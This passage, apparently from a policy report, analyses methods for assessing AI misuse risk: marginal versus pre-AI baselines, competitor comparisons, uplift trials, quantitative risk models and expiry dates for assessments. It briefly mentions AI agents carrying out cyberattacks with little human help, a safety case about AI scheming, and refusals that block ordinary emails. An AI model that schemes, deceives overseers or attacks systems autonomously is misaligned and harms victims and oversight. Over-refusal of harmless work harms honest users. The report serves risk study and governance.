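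The 2018 report's general reasoning was better than its examples. Brundage and colleagues predicted that AI would let more people carry out familiar attacks, and that greater distance from victims would make some people more willing to try. They illustrated the second point with an assassin who uses an autonomous weapon instead of a handgun. The same reasoning applies to a pupil who uses an app to make a humiliating picture of a classmate without ever having to face them.

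### Does a more capable model do more harm?

If ordinary offenders with simple tools do much of the damage, testing only the most capable models will miss a lot of it. That fits the finding in Hoffmann's 2025 study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that harm had so far correlated only weakly with a model's capability.

Hoffmann used the incidents to identify six ways in which AI use leads to harm, including misuse, systems built to do harm, and failure. Hoffmann then applied these categories to a random sample of 200 entries from the AI Incident Database to check whether they still fitted newer cases. AI failures contributed to 89 of these entries. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary system or built one for a harmful purpose.

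Many of the harmful systems were simple and had a single purpose. One was an algorithm used in American courts to predict reoffending, which wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Such cases show that a system needn't be powerful to do serious harm. But Hoffmann's conclusion rests on examples, not a calculated correlation, and many of the examples are accidents, so it is weaker evidence about deliberate misuse. Simple systems have also been in use longer, which gave them more time to cause incidents.

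Evidence from 2026 still supports the finding for fraud, forged documents and sexual images. Atherton describes the dominant pattern as "industrialized plausibility", in which cheap, realistic fakes spread widely and few people check them. A fake endorsement only has to fool someone until they pay, and a sexual image can serve its purpose even when viewers know it is fake. Once a model can make fakes good enough for these uses, a better model may add little risk.

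The finding no longer holds for hacking. More capable models made the largely automated espionage campaign of 2025 possible, though the tools connected to them also mattered.

Combining all incidents hides this difference. Between February and July 2026, Atherton put 23 of 257 new entries, or 9%, in the groups for cybersecurity and AI agents, and some of those were accidents. A correlation across all the entries would mostly reflect the other 91%. It would also count a single faked photograph the same as a break-in that affected thousands of people. A weak correlation so far is therefore little reason to worry less about strong models, though it is a good reason to pay attention to weak ones.

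### Preparing for what is not on the list

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six-step procedure covers only harms that somebody has thought of, and no procedure could list all the others. But most of the omissions were familiar offences, since people forged documents, lied to the police and humiliated classmates long before they had AI. An assessor in 2022 could have asked which of these offences were rare mainly because a convincing picture was hard to make. Asking who accepts a picture or document as proof would have led the assessor to banks, courts and the police. It would also have helped to read the developer's list of intended benefits and consider how a dishonest user could exploit each one.

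A longer list also produces more false alarms, because almost any useful ability can help somebody commit an offence. Some uses are hardly worth predicting one by one. In January 2026 scammers reportedly sent a Florida couple an AI-made picture of their missing puppy and asked them to pay a vet's bill. A developer who foresaw this might still have been unable to prevent it, because a request for a picture of an injured puppy is usually innocent. Hoffmann describes the same difficulty with phishing emails, because a model that refuses to write them will probably refuse some ordinary emails too.

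The recipient of a fake is often better placed to stop this kind of fraud. A city can check that money has reached its account before accepting a picture of a transfer as proof, and a pet owner can phone the vet. These checks work whether the fake was made with AI or Photoshop, and they don't require anyone to predict the fraudster's exact story.

If nobody predicted a misuse, the next best thing is to find out about it quickly. Hoffmann recommends that governments require organisations to report AI incidents, with details of the system involved. Voluntary records can be very slow. A fake advertisement using the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić appeared in 2023, but it entered the AI Incident Database only in the spring of 2026, after Atherton searched the Balkan press for missed cases.

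## Methods for judging new capabilities, tested against the record

An estimate of added risk depends on which baseline the assessor subtracts. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, compares two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. Developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the same inconsistency.

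The choice of baseline can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a type of fraud cost victims $100 million a year before modern AI, and a developer may release any model that raises losses by no more than 5% from their level just before the release. Ten models are released one after another, and each raises losses by exactly 5%.

| After release | Yearly losses | Rise since the previous release | Rise since before AI |
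|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $105.0 million | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | $121.6 million | 5% | 22% |
| 7 | $140.7 million | 5% | 41% |
| 10 | $162.9 million | 5% | 63% |

Ten models that each raise losses by 5% can all pass a per-release limit, yet losses end up 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A limit of 20% above the pre-AI level would stop the fourth model. Lowering the per-release limit would not solve the problem, because a developer could reach the same total with twenty releases that each add about 2.5%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms rather than percentages, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

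The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, calls this gradual accumulation "risk creep". But it also sees problems with a fixed baseline, because threats change for reasons unrelated to AI and a company that keeps to an old standard may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards.

A fixed baseline also needs the right date. Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022 and ElevenLabs opened its voice-cloning service in January 2023, so a baseline of 2023 technology already includes tools behind much of the harm from fake images and voices. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses the best models of 2023 as the baseline for its threshold on new chemical and biological weapons. That date is reasonable for those weapons, but using it for image generators would leave out most of the misuse risk they had added.

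### Comparing a model with its competitors

Some companies compare their models with models their rivals have released. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks of 13 AI developers and found that at least six allowed for this, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

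Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can reliably judge a rival's model and safeguards from outside. In 2025 Anthropic could not say definitively whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. Even if the comparison is accurate, weaker safeguards leave the risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both together.

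The Grok scandal shows how these conditions can fail. Grok produced many times as many sexual fakes of real people as the leading websites that sold them, so many of its users had evidently not been using those sites. They were already on X, where they only had to reply to a photograph. A comparison with competitors might have suggested that Grok's image editing would add little, because many websites already sold such fakes by January 2026.

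### An objection to marginal risk, and a reply

The machine-learning professor David Krueger objects to any use of marginal risk to decide whether a danger is acceptable. If a careless laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, the existence of a second, equally careless laboratory does not excuse it. Krueger also notes that there are only about three to ten leading AI developers, so an equal share of the total risk would be between a tenth and a third, and if the total is intolerable, a tenth of it probably is too.

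The laboratory example works because accidents at the two sites are separate events, which together give about a 2% chance of a pandemic each month. Misuse can be different, because one criminal can choose between two similar tools. Suppose a new fraud tool attracts 40,000 criminals who already use an equivalent one, plus 2,000 newcomers. Compared with a world without AI, the new tool serves 42,000 criminals, but withholding it would stop only the 2,000 newcomers, because the rest would keep using the old one. Ignoring existing alternatives would therefore overstate the effect of withholding the tool by a factor of 21. OpenAI's restrictions on Voice Engine probably did little to reduce organised fraud, because criminals could use similar tools instead.

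Anthropic makes a related argument for its current policy. It says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It therefore no longer commits to reaching an acceptable level of risk regardless of what its competitors do.

The reply is weaker when every developer relies on it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the risks they expect from rivals' future models, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Stability AI's founder reasoned this way in 2022 when he said a rise in fake images was coming anyway. Williams and colleagues compare the problem to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's owner can say its own precautions would have made no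 difference, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

Krueger's objection and the reply are partly about different decisions. Total risk is more useful for judging whether governments or the industry need to act together, and marginal risk for judging what one developer can achieve alone. A developer can report both. Anthropic, for example, promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If a marginal comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent wider interests, must both approve the risk report.

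### Plausibility, performance and observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposes three stages for assessing whether people will use a particular system for a particular harmful purpose. In the first, plausibility, experts find out whether the system can serve that purpose at all. A system that comes close may count as capable, because users often improve models after release. In the second, performance, researchers measure how well, reliably and cheaply the system works compared with other tools. In the third, observed use, investigators look for real cases and ask who is using the system, for what and how often.

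Performance tests can take place outside a laboratory. In one experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, researchers sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the machine-written letters only slightly less often. But observed use can differ from what experts expected. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged came from criminals hiding their activities with encryption.

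This framework would have worked best for image generation, given the evidence available at the time. Goldstein and Sastry advise assessors to look at how people misused earlier systems. In 2022, that would have led them to Deeptrace's count of pornographic deepfakes and to the Telegram service that produced fake nudes. They would also have identified fraud as a likely use of cloned voices, since there were reports of it by 2019. They would have correctly judged GPT-2 to be low-risk because its writing was unreliable and there was no known misuse.

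This method would also have been right about Codex, but it would have given little warning about later code models. Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge that observed use of one system may not predict how people use its successors. Similarly, an assessor of open-weight models in early 2024 could have been right about sexual images and still missed the later rise in hacking ability. In biology, a small measured benefit and the absence of known attacks would not have settled the risk of a rare catastrophe.

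Like the six-step procedure, the framework covers only uses that somebody has thought of. Someone who investigated voice cloning only in family-emergency scams could have missed celebrity investment fraud, which uses the same capability.

### Trials with people

A human uplift trial measures performance directly. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. Testing the model alone shows whether the people contribute anything or just pass on the model's answers. When the real task would be dangerous, researchers substitute a safe one. They should first check that performance on the substitute predicts performance on similar tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that trials don't always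 find.

The number of participants needed is a serious obstacle. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. If 5% of novices succeed without a model, the standard formula gives a trial size of about 150 people to detect a rise to 25% with one, which is roughly the size of Active Site's biology trial. Detecting a rise to 10% takes about 1,400 people. A laboratory trial that large would be very hard to run, but a doubling in the success rate could matter a great deal if millions of people had access to the model.

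*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) acknowledges that most such studies will be too small for conventional statistical tests. It recommends combining the numerical results with observations of how participants work, and splitting the procedure into separate parts so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. Splitting the procedure would produce more evidence about the later steps, which few novices otherwise reach.

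A trial could have exposed the weakness in the Photoshop argument. In late 2022, researchers could have asked beginners to put a consenting volunteer into a harmless invented scene, using either photo-editing software or an image model adapted to that person's face. The model would probably have saved them a lot of time. A similar trial of voice cloning would have shown that beginners could do what had previously taken a skilled impressionist, but it would not have shown which frauds would earn the most.

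Trials would have been less useful for political text. In the Cornell studies of GPT-2, researchers supplied the readers, so the studies could not test whether a propagandist would find any. A trial of Codex with beginners would probably have supported OpenAI's low-risk verdict but provided little evidence about the agents that later carried out attacks with hardly any human help. Researchers did run trials in biology, but the results were too uncertain to settle the question. Participants in a trial of an open-weight model would need a version with the safeguards removed, like the one OpenAI used to test gpt-oss.

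Trials can also take months, and developers release new models much more often than that. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using earlier trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then estimating the uplift of new models from their scores, with human trials as spot checks. This depends on a stable relationship between scores and uplift, which may not hold. In biology, models outscored virologists on written questions without clearly helping novices in the laboratory.

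### Risk models that start without AI

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the research group SaferAI, first estimates the number of attempts, their chances of success and the damage in a world without language models. Experts then estimate how these numbers would change if a model could do every task in a benchmark up to a given level of difficulty. They give a best guess and a range, discuss their answers and revise them. A computer repeatedly draws values from the ranges to show how uncertain the total risk estimate is.

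The SaferAI team deliberately falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. There was only one reviewer, but the result suggests that the baseline estimates were not arbitrary. The experts' estimates of what AI would change are harder to check.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applied the method to nine types of cyberattack and found that the AI of the time raised the estimated risk in seven. It advised against basing decisions on the exact figures yet. Even so, a numerical prediction is much easier to prove wrong than a prediction that damage will rise "significantly". If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and reported losses barely change, the modellers know they have a discrepancy to explain.

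This method would probably have done best on political fakes. Treating audience reach as a separate step would have shown why better or cheaper writing might change so little. The method might also have directed attention to the most expensive kind of voice fraud. Modellers who started with the losses to each type of fraud would have had good reason to examine investment scams, which were already very costly without AI.

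For code models, the estimates for harder benchmark tasks would have been more useful than a verdict on Codex alone, because they would also have applied to more capable successors. Such estimates don't depend on predicting when those successors will arrive. In 2025, experts in biology and biosecurity were badly wrong about when AI would match a top team of virologists, but they had also estimated how much the risk would rise if it did. It is still unclear whether those estimates were right, and Righetti's very wide ranges for a similar risk show how little a risk model can narrow the estimate when data are scarce.

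The method might have underestimated the harm from sexual images of private people. SaferAI's cyber models measure harm in dollars, and a pupil's humiliation has no obvious dollar value. Counting victims would avoid this problem. For open-weight models, the modellers would also have to add up harm over all the years a downloaded model remains useful, not just one year.

### Giving a verdict an expiry date

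None of these methods can keep a verdict accurate after the model, the tools around it or its users change. *R-BED* (2026) therefore proposes a register that records each claim about an AI system with its evidence, the exact configuration tested, the uncertainty and the person responsible. Each entry has a review date and may have an expiry date. For claims with serious consequences, the register must also list changes that would invalidate the evidence. The response to a change depends on its size and on how much the claim relies on the part that changed.

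| Importance of the changed part to the claim | Small fix | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) takes a stricter approach from DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools. As the paper describes it, approval under DO-330 lapses by default when circumstances change, and the applicant has to show that it is still valid. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also recommends approvals that last for a limited time or lapse after a material change, but it notes that there is no consensus on how much more capable a model must become before it needs a new assessment.

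For misuse, the list of triggers for review should include changes outside the developer's control. A verdict that a model can't carry out a whole attack should be reviewed when someone publishes a new agent framework such as ARTEX, even if the model hasn't changed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends asking how long a safety argument will remain valid and what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The case it examines is about deception by an AI system, and the developer is working to build some of the abilities that would undermine the argument. The same is true of misuse, since developers want their models to get better at programming and biology.

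Expiry dates on assessments would have helped with some past errors. If OpenAI's July 2021 verdict on Codex had expired after a year, people would have had less excuse for citing it when ChatGPT came out. A one-year limit on the biology trials of January 2024 would have required a new assessment before Anthropic introduced its precautions in May 2025. But a year can be too long. The success rate of OpenAI's models on hacking challenges nearly tripled in three months of 2025, so a review triggered by test scores would have worked better than a date alone. Neither kind of review would have corrected the Photoshop argument, which was already wrong when people made it. By the time a review finds a problem with an open-weight model, people may have downloaded copies that nobody can withdraw.

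Anthropic's July 2026 policy comes fairly close to this approach. It requires a new risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when the company publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Each report must discuss changes since the last one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the reports assess both overall and marginal risk. But the policy has no provision for an old conclusion to lapse if the next report is late.

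These reports must cover threats from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. Hacking is not on that list, though Anthropic may include it. A new outside tool does not require an update between reports. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, so it would not cover a low-risk verdict on fake images or voice fraud.

Short intervals between tests can also lead to rushed work. Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and used the extra time to improve them. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing. Six months is reasonable for slow human trials, but automated tests of hacking ability could run much more often.

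OpenAI's rule about competitors is also a review trigger, but it can only lead to weaker safeguards. Among government assessments, NTIA's 2024 report on open weights had some of the right features, since it limited its advice to the present and called for monitoring, but President Trump rescinded the order that had called for the report six months after it came out. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* claims that no current document for governing AI adequately states when it will become outdated. This is a strict test, because a law or company policy that requires regular reviews can still fail it.

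Warnings need review dates too. The staged release of GPT-2 had reviews built in. Without reviews, a precaution can remain in place long after similar models are freely available, when it inconveniences honest users but prevents little misuse.
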